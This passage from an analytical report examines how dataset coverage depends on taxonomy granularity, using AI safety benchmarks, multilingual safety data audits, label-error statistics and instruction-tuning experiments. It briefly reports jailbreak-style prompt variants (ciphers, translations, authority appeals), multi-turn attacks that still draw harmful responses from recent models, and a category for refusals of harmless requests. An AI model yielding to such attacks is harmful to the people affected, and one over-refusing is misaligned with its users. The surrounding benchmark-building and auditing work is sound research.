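AIR-Bench has the same advantage when its builders compare it with the other three. SORRY-Bench, for instance, has separate categories for crimes against animals, environmental crimes and the promotion of ethical beliefs. None of the 45 category names in AIR 2024 refers to these subjects, although some leaves or prompts may cover them. Mapping AIR-Bench onto SORRY-Bench's 44 categories would show how much of its lead depends on the choice of taxonomy.

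AIR 2024 still has the advantage of being based on laws and policies. A company that has to follow them has good reason to care about a score of 71% on the list, a reason it would not have if the list were based on researchers' intuitions. But Zeng and colleagues concede in the workshop version that using only three jurisdictions probably gives too little weight to risks that matter elsewhere.

Even when a dataset is built to cover its own taxonomy, its measured coverage also depends on the minimum number of prompts required per category. SORRY-Bench has exactly 10 prompts in each category, so its coverage is 100% at a minimum of 10 and 0% at 11.

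AIR-Bench's measured coverage depends on what counts as a separate prompt. Its 5,694 prompts come from 1,873 base prompts, which a language model rewrote in uncommon dialects or with appeals to authority. The average leaf has 18 prompts but only six base prompts. If a leaf needs ten base prompts to count as covered, at most 187 leaves (60%) could qualify. Xie and colleagues likewise made 20 variants of every SORRY-Bench prompt, including misspellings, translations and ciphers. The 8,800 variants test whether a model still refuses when the wording changes, but each category contains only ten different requests.

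### Balance depends on the level

Xie and colleagues built SORRY-Bench partly because earlier datasets were unbalanced. They merged the category lists of ten earlier datasets and split broad categories such as "Illegal Activities" into narrower ones. GPT-4 then sorted the datasets' prompts into the new categories. Four of the researchers read every prompt that didn't fit any category and revised the taxonomy. They repeated the process until nobody saw a need for further changes.

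Much of the taxonomy therefore came from the datasets that Xie and colleagues then compared against it. A harm missing from all ten datasets and their category lists could enter the taxonomy only if one of the researchers thought of it, so the comparison is better suited to finding categories with few examples than to finding missing categories.

The audit found many categories with few prompts. The collection contained 3,656 classified prompts, an average of 83 per category. Fraud, system intrusion, sexual content and social stereotypes had far more than average. Self-harm had about a third as many prompts as fraud, and crimes against animals and violations of personal data also had few. A coverage measure that counts a category as covered once it has one prompt would not show this imbalance.

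After Xie and colleagues removed duplicates and poor prompts, many categories had fewer than ten left, so their nine collectors wrote new ones. Only 26 of the final 440 prompts (6%) are identical to existing ones. Judging the shortage by that figure would overstate it, because the collectors also reworded existing prompts to make them more specific and to phrase them all as instructions.

The finished benchmark is balanced across its 44 categories but not across the four domains above them:

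| Domain | Categories | Prompts | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech generation | 5 | 50 | 11% |
| Assistance with crimes or torts | 19 | 190 | 43% |
| Potentially inappropriate topics | 15 | 150 | 34% |
| Potentially unqualified advice | 5 | 50 | 11% |

Giving each domain 110 prompts would have meant 22 for each kind of hate speech and about six for each kind of crime. A dataset can be balanced across both domains and categories only if every domain has the same number of categories.

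Balance also means different things in different taxonomies. In SORRY-Bench, 2% of the prompts are in the single category for advice on discrimination, or 7% if social stereotypes and insults to social groups are included. In AIR 2024, 19% of the narrowest categories are about discrimination. If two builders each used one of these taxonomies and gave every narrow category the same number of prompts, both could fairly call their datasets balanced, but the datasets would have very different amounts of material on discrimination.

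### Labels that builders keep to themselves

An outside auditor can measure coverage only at the levels for which labels are available. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a safety dataset, used 55 subcategories to retrieve its material but released labels for only 15 categories.

Suppose each of the 15 released categories contains some of the 55 subcategories, and an auditor finds items in all 15 categories. Coverage is then 100% at the released level, but at the finer level it could be anywhere from 27% (15 of 55) to 100%, because a category counts as covered if even one of its subcategories contains an item.

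The auditor could relabel the items with a language model, but the new labels would depend on how that model applied the 55 definitions and might differ from the builders' own. Releasing the original subcategory labels would avoid this with almost no effort. The charts in the AIR-Bench papers create a similar problem. A table of 45 rows and three columns would have given exact figures instead of the wide limits above.

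### Crossing harms with languages

An auditor can also make a taxonomy finer without adding subcategories by combining two attributes. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited safety data in Hausa, Swahili and French against six categories of harm. They examined 25 language slices, each made up of one resource's material in one language, and matched the resources' own labels to the six categories by definition rather than by name.

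Three languages and six harms make 18 cells. "Native" in the table means people wrote the material in that language or researchers collected it there. "Transcreated" means native speakers adapted a translation to their own culture.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | None | Transcreated | Native |
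| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Transcreated | Native |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated | Native | Translated |

Every harm has native data in at least one language, and every language has native data for at least one harm, so each attribute has 100% coverage when counted separately. However, only 10 of the 18 combinations of harm and language have native data.

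| What the auditor counts | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Harms with native data in at least one language | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| Cells with data of any origin | 16 of 18 | 89% |
| Cells with native data | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| Harms with native data in all three languages | 2 of 6 | 33% |

All four figures describe the same material. A dataset collection could accurately be described as having full native coverage of six harms and three languages, counted separately, even if a developer who needed native self-harm data in Hausa or Swahili would find none. For Hausa, the audit found no self-harm data of any origin.

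Figures for a single language are probably the most useful to a developer. Hausa has native data for two of the six harms (33%), while Swahili and French each have it for four (67%). The amount of data available in a language doesn't fully explain the gaps. French has no native data on misinformation, but Swahili does because researchers collected political posts around an election.

Some of the ten native cells are based on little evidence. Swahili's extremism data covers only incitement. Excluding it would leave nine native cells, with native data for five of the six harms. The French native data on self-harm and sexual content comes from a single resource, Aya Red-teaming, whose French slice has about 900 prompts. Without that slice, native coverage would fall from ten cells to eight (44%), and the number of harms with native data in any language would fall from six to four.

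Item counts can also be misleading. One Swahili resource has 101,014 labelled items, but it merges three earlier collections, and four entries in the audit draw on the same pool of tweets. Swahili has ten slices, French eight and Hausa seven, yet Swahili has no more native cells than French.

Coverage falls again if we add a third attribute and separate single-turn from multi-turn data, which turns the 18 cells into 36. Onuoha and colleagues found multi-turn data for the two African languages only in one synthetic, machine-translated resource, and the French equivalent is also synthetic and translated. All 18 multi-turn cells therefore lack native data, and native coverage drops from 56% to 28%. This gap matters because, in a 2026 study by Marx and Dunaiski that Onuoha and colleagues cite, recent models mostly resisted translated single-turn attacks in low-resource languages but still gave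 harmful responses to multi-turn attacks roughly 42% to 71% of the time.

Some safety data falls outside the grid. A Swahili test of AI agents, to which Kenya's AI safety institute contributed, has 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Neither subject fits any of the six harms, so the tasks don't increase category coverage.

### When cells outnumber items

Three languages and six harms make a grid of only 18 cells. ATBench, another safety benchmark, classifies its items by three attributes with 8, 14 and 10 categories. That makes 32 categories in total and 1,120 possible combinations.

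Each item belongs to one category of every attribute, so 14 well-chosen items could cover all 32 categories while covering only 1.25% of the 1,120 combinations. Covering every combination takes at least 1,120 items, or 11,200 if coverage requires at least ten items in each combination. If all combinations were equally likely, 1,000 random items would cover about 59% of them.

Many of the 1,120 combinations may make no sense, just as some products in Armenter and Koren's trade data could never have been shipped to some countries. An auditor who includes these combinations in the denominator will report gaps that nobody could fill. Removing them requires a judgement about each one, and removing too many will hide real gaps.

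Counting pairs of categories is a practical compromise. The three attributes give 8 × 14 + 8 × 10 + 14 × 10 = 332 pairs, and 140 carefully chosen items can include every pair at least once, though they would cover only 12.5% of the full combinations. Counting pairs would reveal a gap involving two attributes, such as the missing Hausa self-harm data, but could miss one that appears only when three particular categories occur together.

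## Labelling errors at fine levels of a taxonomy

The calculations so far assume that every item has the right label, but the language model or person assigning the labels gets some of them wrong. These errors can distort coverage in two ways. False coverage occurs when a category has no items but the labeller puts an item from elsewhere into it. A false gap occurs when a category has items but the labeller assigns them to a sibling category, or only to the parent. Mix-ups between siblings don't change the parent's count, so they affect coverage at the leaves but not at the level above.

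### How few errors it takes to fill an empty category

Let e be the probability that an item wrongly gets the label of one particular empty category. If errors are independent, the occupancy formula applies with e in place of p_k.

```
chance of false coverage = 1 − (1 − e)^N  ≈  1 − exp(−N × e)
```

With 10,000 items, an error rate of one in 10,000 gives a 63% chance of false coverage, and a rate of five in 10,000 raises it to 99%. A higher threshold lowers the chance by an amount that depends on the error rate.

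| Threshold | False coverage, e = 0.0001 | False coverage, e = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 99% |
| 2 | 26% | 96% |
| 3 | 8% | 88% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 56% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 3% |

The threshold also has to grow with the dataset. With 100,000 items and e = 0.0001, 97% of empty categories would pass a threshold of five, instead of 0.4%.

Finer taxonomies can reduce false coverage if the labeller's total error rate stays the same and each error is equally likely to land in any category. Suppose 5% of 10,000 labels are wrong and half of the categories are truly empty, so true coverage is 50%. With 100 categories, nearly every empty category gets at least one mislabelled item, and measured coverage is almost 100%. With 1,000 categories, only about 39% of the empty categories get one, and measured coverage is about 70%.

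Neither assumption is likely to hold, because narrow categories are harder to tell apart and most confusion is between neighbours. If an empty leaf has a sibling with 500 items, and the labeller mistakenly puts 2% of those in the empty leaf, that leaf gets about ten items and passes a threshold of five 97% of the time. A given number of errors fills fewer empty categories when the errors are concentrated than when they are evenly spread, but a threshold is less likely to remove those categories.

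### False gaps

The labeller's recall for a category, r, is the share of the category's items that get the right label. A category with n items looks empty with probability (1 − r)^n if the labeller puts no items from other categories into it. With three items and a recall of 70%, that probability is about 3%.

Raising the threshold to remove false coverage makes false gaps more common. At a threshold of ten and the same recall, a category with 12 items is covered but would appear to fall short 75% of the time.

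The formula is too optimistic when errors are systematic. If a language model always labels investment scams with the broader category "fraud", its recall for "investment scams" is zero, and that category looks empty no matter how many items belong in it.

One way to separate parent-only labels from sibling errors is to compare the whole path from the top of the taxonomy. *Hierarchy-Aware Supervised Uncertainty Estimation for Black-box LLM Taxonomic Reasoning* (2026), which deals with biological classification, uses these measures:

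```
hierarchical precision = (categories on both paths)
                         / (categories on the predicted path)

hierarchical recall    = (categories on both paths)
                         / (categories on the true path)
```

In a taxonomy with two levels below the root, precision and recall can cover both the parent and leaf labels. An item labelled only with its correct parent then has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, while an item placed in a sibling of its correct leaf scores 1/2 on both. Either error can make the correct leaf look uncovered when it isn't, but only the second can also make the sibling leaf look covered when it isn't. An auditor therefore learns more from the two scores than from the share of items with the correct leaf, which treats both errors alike.

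### Correcting the count

An auditor who has measured a labeller's errors on a hand-labelled sample can use simple algebra to correct a category's share of the data. Let p be the true share, q the share the labeller reports, and f the chance that the labeller assigns the category to an item outside it.

```
q = p × r + (1 − p) × f

so  p = (q − f) / (r − f)
```

For a whole taxonomy, the auditor solves one such equation per category, using a confusion matrix. This is a table of how often items from each true category get each label.

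Correcting for labelling errors can change a category's count substantially even when there are few categories. In the four-country study *How People Use ChatGPT*, one of the researchers labelled about 50 conversations per country without seeing the model's labels. For conversations in which the user was mainly expressing something, one of three classes, the model's recall was 0.78 but its precision was only 0.35. If the sample has the same mix of conversations as the full data, about 35 of every 100 conversations the model puts in this class belong there. Those 35 are 78% of the true total, so the true total is about 45. This is consistent with the researchers' treatment of the model's own figure as a noisy upper bound.

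The same approach is impractical at fine levels because the auditor would have to check too many items. If a check of n items finds none wrongly assigned to a category, the rate of such errors could still be as high as about 3/n (a 95% confidence limit). Showing that this rate is below 0.0001 would take 30,000 checked items, three times the dataset in the example. A full confusion matrix for the 314 leaves of AIR 2024 would have 98,596 cells.

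A corrected share also doesn't show whether a sparse category has any correctly labelled items. Suppose six of 10,000 items have a given label. If e is 0.0001, errors alone would produce six or more only 0.06% of the time, so at least one of the six is almost certainly labelled correctly. If e is 0.0005, errors alone would produce six or more 38% of the time.

For sparse categories, reading the items is easier. At a threshold of one, a reviewer can stop at the first correct item in each category. With 500 empty categories and e = 0.0001, the reviewer would read about 500 stray items, or 5% of the dataset, plus a few from each sparse category that is truly covered. This would remove nearly all the false coverage without creating false gaps.

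Finding false gaps takes more work because the reviewer has to search the parent and sibling categories for the missing items. If 1% of a sibling's items belong in the apparently empty leaf, reading a random sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one misplaced item.

### How accurate are InsTag's tags?

Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 4,000 cases from their tagged data, half for precision and half for consistency. Each precision case was a query with all its tags, and it failed if any tag was wrong. Each consistency case was a tag with a random set of instructions that carried it, and it failed if the tag's meaning differed between instructions. GPT-4 passed 96.1% of the precision cases and 86.6% of the consistency cases.

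Three people then labelled 40 of the 4,000 cases, and a majority passed every one. A sample this small is weak support. If 20 of the cases tested each property, 20 passes out of 20 would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

Lu and colleagues also tested the judges on cases they had deliberately spoiled, for example by swapping in similar but wrong tags. GPT-4 wrongly passed 6.1% of the spoiled precision cases and 7.8% of the spoiled consistency cases, while the human majority passed 0% and 14.3%. If GPT-4 never failed a good case, the correction formula lowers its precision figure from 96.1% to 95.8% and its consistency figure from 86.6% to 85.5%. GPT-4's wrong passes therefore have little effect on the results, unless real errors are harder to spot than planted ones.

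The reported Cohen's kappa between GPT-4 and the human majority is 0.92 for precision and 0.75 for consistency. These figures presumably include the spoiled cases, because the majority passed all the original cases, and kappa is zero or undefined when one rater passes everything.

These results suggest that wrong tags had little effect on the random subset's 71.9% coverage. If errors are independent and each query has the pool's average of 4.48 tags, a 96.1% pass rate per query means about 99.1% of individual tags are correct. The subset would then contain about 240 wrong tags, which could raise its coverage by at most 3.7 percentage points.

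The consistency result is more concerning. About 13% of the tags tested have more than one meaning, so a dataset can cover such a tag while containing nothing about one of the tag's meanings.

Lu and colleagues did not measure recall, so their evaluation provides no evidence about false gaps, though they mention elsewhere that ChatGPT may not return every tag that applies to a query. Changing the tagger also changes the exact tags. On 1,000 held-out samples, their smaller model, InsTagger, had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 31.8% against the original tags when only exact matches counted, and 73.4% when tags with similar meanings also counted. An auditor who switched taggers could therefore see individual tags appear and disappear even though the descriptions of the data were broadly the same.

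### Agreement at different levels of one taxonomy

A test of whether finer levels are harder to label should keep the items and labellers the same and change only the level. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*. They took taxonomies that software researchers had made by hand, along with the original material, and had GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 independently assign each item to a leaf. They then measured agreement at each level using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. The table gives the seven taxonomies with more than one level.

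| Material | Top categories | Leaves | Agreement, top level | Agreement, leaves | Leaves used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Dockerfiles | 7 | 29 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 86% |
| Common-sense bugs | 3 | 23 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 100% |
| Quantum software issues | 5 | 69 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 89% |
| C++ feature bugs | 6 | 17 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 100% |
| Fairness software issues | 6 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 100% |
| Semantic code errors | 7 | 13 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 95% |
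| Syntactic code errors | 7 | 14 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 98% |

Agreement was lower at the leaves in five taxonomies and slightly higher in two. It can rise because chance agreement is lower with more categories. Agreement fell by at least 0.10 in the three taxonomies with more than four leaves per top category, and changed by less than 0.07 in the others. In taxonomies that two automated methods built from the same material, average agreement was lower at the leaves in all seven cases.

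The last column is category coverage at a threshold of one. For syntactic code errors, the models used 98% of the leaves even though they often assigned the same item to different leaves. Coverage can therefore be high even when labels are unreliable. However, the study measures agreement rather than accuracy, and all three models can assign an item to the same wrong leaf.

Smaller studies with human labellers show a similar pattern. In *Automating Explanation Need Management in App Reviews* (2025), developers put fewer than half of the reviews in the right category. When the researchers merged the categories into broader ones, that share rose to between 54% and 72%. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) compared a second annotator's tags with the main annotator's. Precision and recall averaged 0.64 for top-level tags and 0.44 for lower-level ones.

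### Three, five or seven categories

Fadli (2025), in *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*, sorts chatbot responses into five types, such as appropriate refusals and refusals of harmless requests, and compares this scheme with schemes of three and seven categories. A trained classifier reached 96.8% accuracy with three categories, 94.2% with five and 89.1% with seven. Agreement between annotators was 0.87 with five categories and 0.72 with seven.

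The direction is plausible, but the comparison is too poorly documented to rely on. The methods section gives the three categories as aligned, misaligned and refusal, while the supplement lists helpful, refusal and other, with an accuracy of 96.1%. For the seven-category version, Fadli describes only splitting one of the five categories in two, which would make six categories, not seven. The comparison also lacks sample sizes and confidence intervals.

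The paper's error rates for the five-category classifier illustrate how false coverage arises. The classifier labelled 2.1% of helpful, aligned responses as helpful but misaligned, which Fadli reasonably calls a low rate. But given 1,000 such responses and no misaligned ones, it would label about 21 as misaligned, so the empty category would almost always pass a threshold of ten.

### Agreement in different datasets

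Agreement scores from different datasets are much weaker evidence about granularity, because the texts, annotators and definitions change too. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers labelled 300 chatbot conversations as completed, partially completed or not completed. Their kappa was only 0.25, largely because they disagreed about conversations with no real task, such as a user just saying "Hi". In *OnCoCo 1.0* (2025), trained annotators sorted online counselling messages using a 66-category scheme, with a kappa of 0.84.

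Only six of the 25 language slices in the safety datasets that Onuoha and colleagues audited report agreement between annotators, and those six use different statistics. The values range from 0.13 for Kenyan social media passages to 0.75 for Hausa tweets. Both come from schemes with three labels, so the number of categories cannot explain the difference.

Onuoha and colleagues treat low agreement as evidence about taxonomies rather than annotators. They argue that if trained local annotators cannot agree whether a passage is derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous, the categories probably don't match a distinction the community makes. This is a reasonable explanation for the 0.13, since that scale was designed for comparisons between countries. But such a mismatch can't be the only cause of low agreement. The AfriHate dataset uses the same labels for Hausa, where agreement is 0.75, and Swahili,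 where it is 0.55. In another Swahili dataset, agreement rose from 0.435 to 0.552 over successive rounds of labelling, so practice or clearer instructions may also help.

### Reliability of the rare categories

Coverage at a fine level depends mostly on rare categories, and overall agreement can be high even when people or models label them badly. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* reports that annotators agreed 98.99% of the time on whether one rare tag applied, yet kappa was close to zero. Nearly all of that agreement was on items without the tag. If two annotators each apply a tag to five of 1,000 items and never choose the same item, they still agree on 99% of them.

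An average for a broad category can also hide large differences between its subcategories. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), two researchers classified people's explanations of how they had recognised artificial conversations. The researchers' agreement (kappa) was between 0.66 and 0.75 for the three broad categories, but among the subcategories it ranged from −0.03 for "controversy" to 1.00 for "emojis".

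When items can have two labels, the measured agreement between labellers depends on how agreement is defined. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which classifies web pages, counts two labellers as agreeing if they share at least one label. If one chooses A and B and the other chooses A and C, they count as agreeing even though they disagree about B and C. A rare category could count as covered only because of one of these disputed labels.

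The best classifier in *OnCoCo 1.0* had a kappa of 0.88 against expert labels, but its F1 averaged 0.72 when all categories were weighted equally. The researchers attribute the lower figure largely to rare categories. The 0.72 is more relevant to a coverage audit because category coverage also weights all categories equally.

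## Training experiments on tag coverage and granularity

People who select training data by its tags assume that a dataset with higher coverage will produce a better model. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning the same model on datasets of equal size but different coverage. To test whether granularity also matters, they would have to change the tag list while keeping the data, dataset size and selection rule the same. Most published experiments change several of these at once.

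### Varying coverage with one tag list

In 2023, Lu and colleagues ran a controlled test of tag coverage by building several training sets of 6,000 samples from the four datasets they had pooled. Each set averaged about five tags per sample, but the sets differed in how many of the pool's 6,398 tags they contained. To build each set, they added samples with new tags until they reached a target coverage, then filled the rest with samples whose tags were already in the set. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on each set and had GPT-4 grade its answers to MT-Bench, a conversational test with eight subject areas.

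Scores rose overall as coverage increased, but they were roughly level between 50% and 90% coverage. The random subset, which had 71.9% coverage, scored about the same as the set built to cover 70%, so how the researchers built the sets probably had little effect apart from coverage.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the plateau arises because some tags, such as "software development" and "C++ programming", are less distinct than others. Adding a tag that resembles one already in the set raises coverage, but the model may learn little from it. This is plausible, although it doesn't explain why scores level off at 50% and rise again after 90%.

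Rare tags could also contribute to the plateau. The random subset lacks 28% of the tags, but those tags make up at most about 9% of all tag assignments in the pool. If the other sets also covered common tags first, much of the increase in coverage above 70% came from rare topics. MT-Bench, which has eight subject areas, would be unlikely to detect the difference because it cannot test thousands of topics.

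Higher coverage also left fewer examples per tag. Each set had about 30,000 tag assignments, so each covered tag averaged 9.4 at 50% coverage and 4.7 at 100%. The test therefore measured the combined effect of more tags and fewer examples of each.

In a separate test, the researchers kept coverage at 100% and varied the average number of tags per sample from 6.7 to 16.6 across ten sets. Scores tended to rise with the number of tags, and all ten sets beat the random subset. However, the random subset had lower coverage and fewer tags per sample, so either difference could explain the advantage.

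In the paper's main result, a LLaMA model trained on the 6,000 samples with full tag coverage and an average of 16.56 tags each scored 6.44 on MT-Bench. Vicuna, a LLaMA model trained on about 125,000 samples, scored 6.39. The two training sets differed in source, size and complexity as well as coverage, so this comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of coverage.

### How MIG values a set of labels

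Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MIG*, replaced the count of covered tags with a score that allows for similar tags. Their method works in five steps:

1. Software tags every sample in the pool and gives it a quality score.
2. The tags, which the method calls labels, become the nodes of a graph. An embedding model compares their meanings, and an edge links any two labels with a similarity of at least 0.9.
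3. Each sample adds "information" equal to its quality score to each of its labels.
4. Each label passes part of its information to its neighbours in the graph.
5. The software repeatedly selects the sample that adds most to the dataset's total value, with diminishing returns for each label.

Let w_pq be the similarity between labels p and q if an edge links them, and 0 otherwise. At the strength of propagation that Chen and colleagues chose, the calculation is:

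```
share that label p keeps
   = 1 / (1 + sum of w_pk over its neighbours k)

share that label p passes to neighbour q
   = w_pq / (1 + sum of w_pk over its neighbours k)

value of a dataset
   = sum over labels of (information on the label)^0.8
```

Suppose "C++ programming" and "C++ coding" have a similarity of 0.95 and no other neighbours. If a sample of quality 1 has only the first label, propagation leaves 0.51 units of information on that label and moves 0.49 to the other. A second sample of quality 1 then adds 0.85 to the dataset's value whichever of the two labels it has, compared with 1.00 if its only label is unrelated and has no samples yet. Without propagation, the second sample would add 0.74 if it were labelled "C++ programming" again, but 1.00 if it were labelled "C++ coding", as if that were a new topic.

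With the exponent of 0.8, the value added by each extra sample falls slowly. On a label without neighbours, the 11th sample adds half as much as the first, and the 101st adds about a third. With an exponent near zero, the value would essentially be a count of covered labels, since only the first sample for each label would matter. Chen and colleagues tested several such functions and got the best results with 0.8.

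MIG's score still depends on granularity. If someone splits an isolated label into k near-identical ones, propagation spreads the same information over k nodes, and the exponent multiplies that information's total value by about k^0.2, an increase of 15% for two labels and 58% for ten. Leinster and Cobbold's similarity-sensitive diversity would hardly change, so MIG gives more weight than their measure would to subjects that a tag list divides finely.

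### Changing the number of labels

Chen and colleagues tested six label sets on the 939,000 samples of Tulu 3. They used each set to select 50,000 samples, then fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B on that selection. The overall score is the mean of two averages, one over six benchmarks of knowledge and skills and one over three benchmarks in which a language model judges open-ended answers.

| Labels | Knowledge and skills | Open-ended answers | Overall |
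|---|---|---|---|
| 839 | 65.27 | 42.67 | 53.97 |
| 1,629 | 65.84 | 43.36 | 54.60 |
| 3,070 | 66.85 | 42.58 | 54.71 |
| 4,531 | 67.64 | 42.99 | 55.32 |
| 5,683 | 67.77 | 41.99 | 54.88 |
| 6,738 | 65.61 | 41.65 | 53.63 |

The overall score peaks at 4,531 labels and is lowest at 6,738. Chen and colleagues explain that more labels cover topics in more detail, but that a very large set inevitably includes outliers and poor labels. The best number of labels depends on the benchmark. Scores for knowledge and skills peak at 5,683 labels, and scores for open-ended answers peak at 1,629.

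This experiment comes closest, of those considered here, to varying granularity alone, since the pool, dataset size and selection method stay the same. But Chen and colleagues don't explain how they made the different label sets. Merging similar labels would change only granularity, because every topic would remain under a broader label, whereas raising the minimum frequency would remove rare topics. The number of links in the graph probably changed too, because a shorter label list usually has fewer near-synonyms.

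The paper reports one score per label set and doesn't estimate how much scores would vary between repeated runs, so a difference as small as the 0.11 points between 1,629 and 3,070 labels is weak evidence. The rise and fall in scores across all six sets is more convincing, although the scores span only 1.69 points.

Turning off propagation changed MIG's overall score more than changing the number of labels did. With 4,531 labels, turning it off lowered the score by 2.76 points, to 52.56. Even with the worst-performing label set, MIG scored 0.51 points more than the next best selection method. Its published lead is 2.20 points, but that figure uses the label count that did best on the same benchmarks, so it is probably somewhat too high.

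Chen and colleagues conclude that the best label set depends on the data pool and possibly on MIG's other settings. They used 3,059 labels for a pool of 306,000 samples, 4,531 for Tulu 3, and 5,166 for OpenHermes 2.5, which has about a million samples. The conclusion is reasonable, since a larger pool can provide examples for more labels, but the published comparison of label counts covers only Tulu 3.

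### Selecting for coverage or at random

Chen and colleagues also compared random selection with InsTag's method, which favours samples with many tags, at least one of them new. The table gives overall scores.

| Pool | Base model | Samples selected | InsTag | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | Llama3.1-8B | 50,000 | 51.17 | 51.81 | −0.64 |
| Tulu 3 | Mistral-7B | 50,000 | 49.88 | 48.51 | +1.37 |
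| Tulu 3 | Qwen2.5-7B | 50,000 | 58.48 | 57.32 | +1.16 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | Llama3.1-8B | 50,000 | 45.17 | 44.34 | +0.83 |
| Four chat datasets | Llama3.1-8B | 6,000 | 39.04 | 39.81 | −0.77 |

InsTag did better in three of the five comparisons and worse in two, so its higher coverage brought no consistent benefit. One reason may be that a random sample of this size already contains the common tags. For this test, Chen and colleagues kept tags that occurred at least twice, which left 6,738 after merging. A random selection of 50,000 from Tulu 3's nearly one million samples has a 10% chance of including a given tag that occurs twice in the pool, a 67% chance for one that occurs 20 times, and a 94% chance for one that occurs 50 times. Most of the coverage InsTag can add therefore comes from tags that occur fewer than 50 times in the pool.

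The experiment in the last row of the table nearly repeats the 2023 one, with the same four source datasets and the same number of samples but a newer base model. InsTag again beat random selection on MT-Bench, 6.56 to 6.34, but it averaged lower on the six knowledge and skills benchmarks, 46.19 to 49.69. The largest gap was on HumanEval, a programming test, where InsTag scored 28.66 and random selection 42.69.

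Chen and colleagues suspect that selecting samples with many tags favours long, multi-turn conversations, whereas mathematics and code samples usually have only one turn. If so, the loss comes from InsTag's selection of complex samples and not from its coverage. Separating the two effects would require selecting for coverage while holding the number of tags and turns constant.

Coverage cannot explain why training on a small selection sometimes beats training on the whole pool, because a subset never covers more categories than its pool, at any granularity. Llama3.1-8B scored 55.32 overall when trained on the 50,000 samples that MIG selected and 53.59 when trained on all 939,000. The advantage came from open-ended answers, where the model scored 42.99 with the selection and 38.40 with the full pool. Training on 50,000 random samples also beat the full pool there, with a score of 39.36. The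 full pool did better on knowledge and skills, by 68.79 to 67.64.

### Clusters, tags and tokens

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, compared ways of making a dataset diverse that use units of different sizes. They collected 117,000 instructions from public datasets and had one language model write new responses to all of them to even out quality. They then built datasets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 samples at several levels of diversity and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each. A judge compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on 10,000 random samples, with a score of 50 for a tie.

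The coarsest units were about 2,000 clusters of whole instructions, with each instruction in one cluster. The intermediate units were about 5,000 clusters of tags, with several tags per instruction, and the finest were single tokens (words or pieces of words). The table shows the fitted change in score between the lowest and highest diversity that each method could reach for instructions.

| Unit of diversity | 10,000 samples | 20,000 samples | 30,000 samples |
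|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of instructions | +2.4 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| Clusters of tags | +4.9 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Tokens | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |

Increasing tag diversity raised scores about twice as much as increasing cluster diversity in the two smaller datasets. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that breaking an instruction into its components works better than classifying it as a whole. Their explanation may be right, but the result isn't evidence that 5,000 categories are better than 2,000, because the number of labels per instruction and the labeling method also changed.

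Diversity is also defined differently for clusters and tags. Cluster diversity is the number of clusters in the dataset. Tag diversity is the number of distinct tags divided by the total number of tags, so it falls when samples have more tags. For example, if two datasets of 10,000 samples each contain 4,000 distinct tags, tag diversity is 20% with two tags per sample and 10% with four, although category coverage is the same.

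The range from lowest to highest diversity also depends on dataset size. If every cluster had the average of about 58 instructions, a dataset of 10,000 would have to draw on at least 9% of the clusters, and one of 30,000 on at least 26%. Diversity can therefore vary less among the larger datasets, which may partly explain why their scores changed less.

Finer units did not always help. Diversifying the tokens in instructions lowered scores at every size, while diversifying those in responses raised them by 5.4, 6.7 and 10.1 points. Li and colleagues argue that varied wording in instructions doesn't necessarily mean varied content, whereas the model learns directly from the tokens in responses. An audit that tags only the instructions would miss the variety in responses.

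Rewriting the responses reduced differences in quality but not in length. Across the datasets of 10,000 samples, average response length correlated with the score at 0.73. Li and colleagues repeated the test of response tokens with lengths held near 500 tokens, and diversity still helped. They did not report a similar check for clusters or tags, so longer responses could explain part of the gains for those two. The language model that wrote the responses also served as the judge, although its verdicts reversed those of GPT-4 Turbo in only 8% of 500 comparisons.

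### Entropy over a thousand clusters

Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, tested how well 11 existing diversity measures predict performance. They built 53 datasets of 10,000 samples without selecting for quality, fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on each, and correlated each measure with a combined score from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, another test of open-ended answers.

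Among the 11 measures, entropy over clusters is probably the closest to category coverage. Yang and colleagues divided their pool of about 396,000 samples into K = 1,000 clusters. With a_k as the share of a dataset's samples in cluster k:

```
entropy = − sum over clusters of  a_k × log2(a_k)

effective number of clusters = 2^entropy
```

As in Leinster and Cobbold's measure, the effective number expresses diversity as a number of equally full categories. Unlike coverage, it depends on how evenly samples are spread. A dataset with one sample in each of 999 clusters and 9,001 in the last cluster has 100% coverage but only 2.8 effective clusters.

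Entropy had a correlation of 0.86 with performance on LLaMA-3-8B, the highest of the 11 measures. In a smaller test with 25 datasets and Qwen-2.5-7B, its correlation was 0.63. Yang and colleagues also proposed their own measure, NovelSum, which combines the distances between samples with how densely the pool fills the space around them. NovelSum had a correlation of 0.97 on LLaMA-3-8B and 0.90 on Qwen-2.5-7B.

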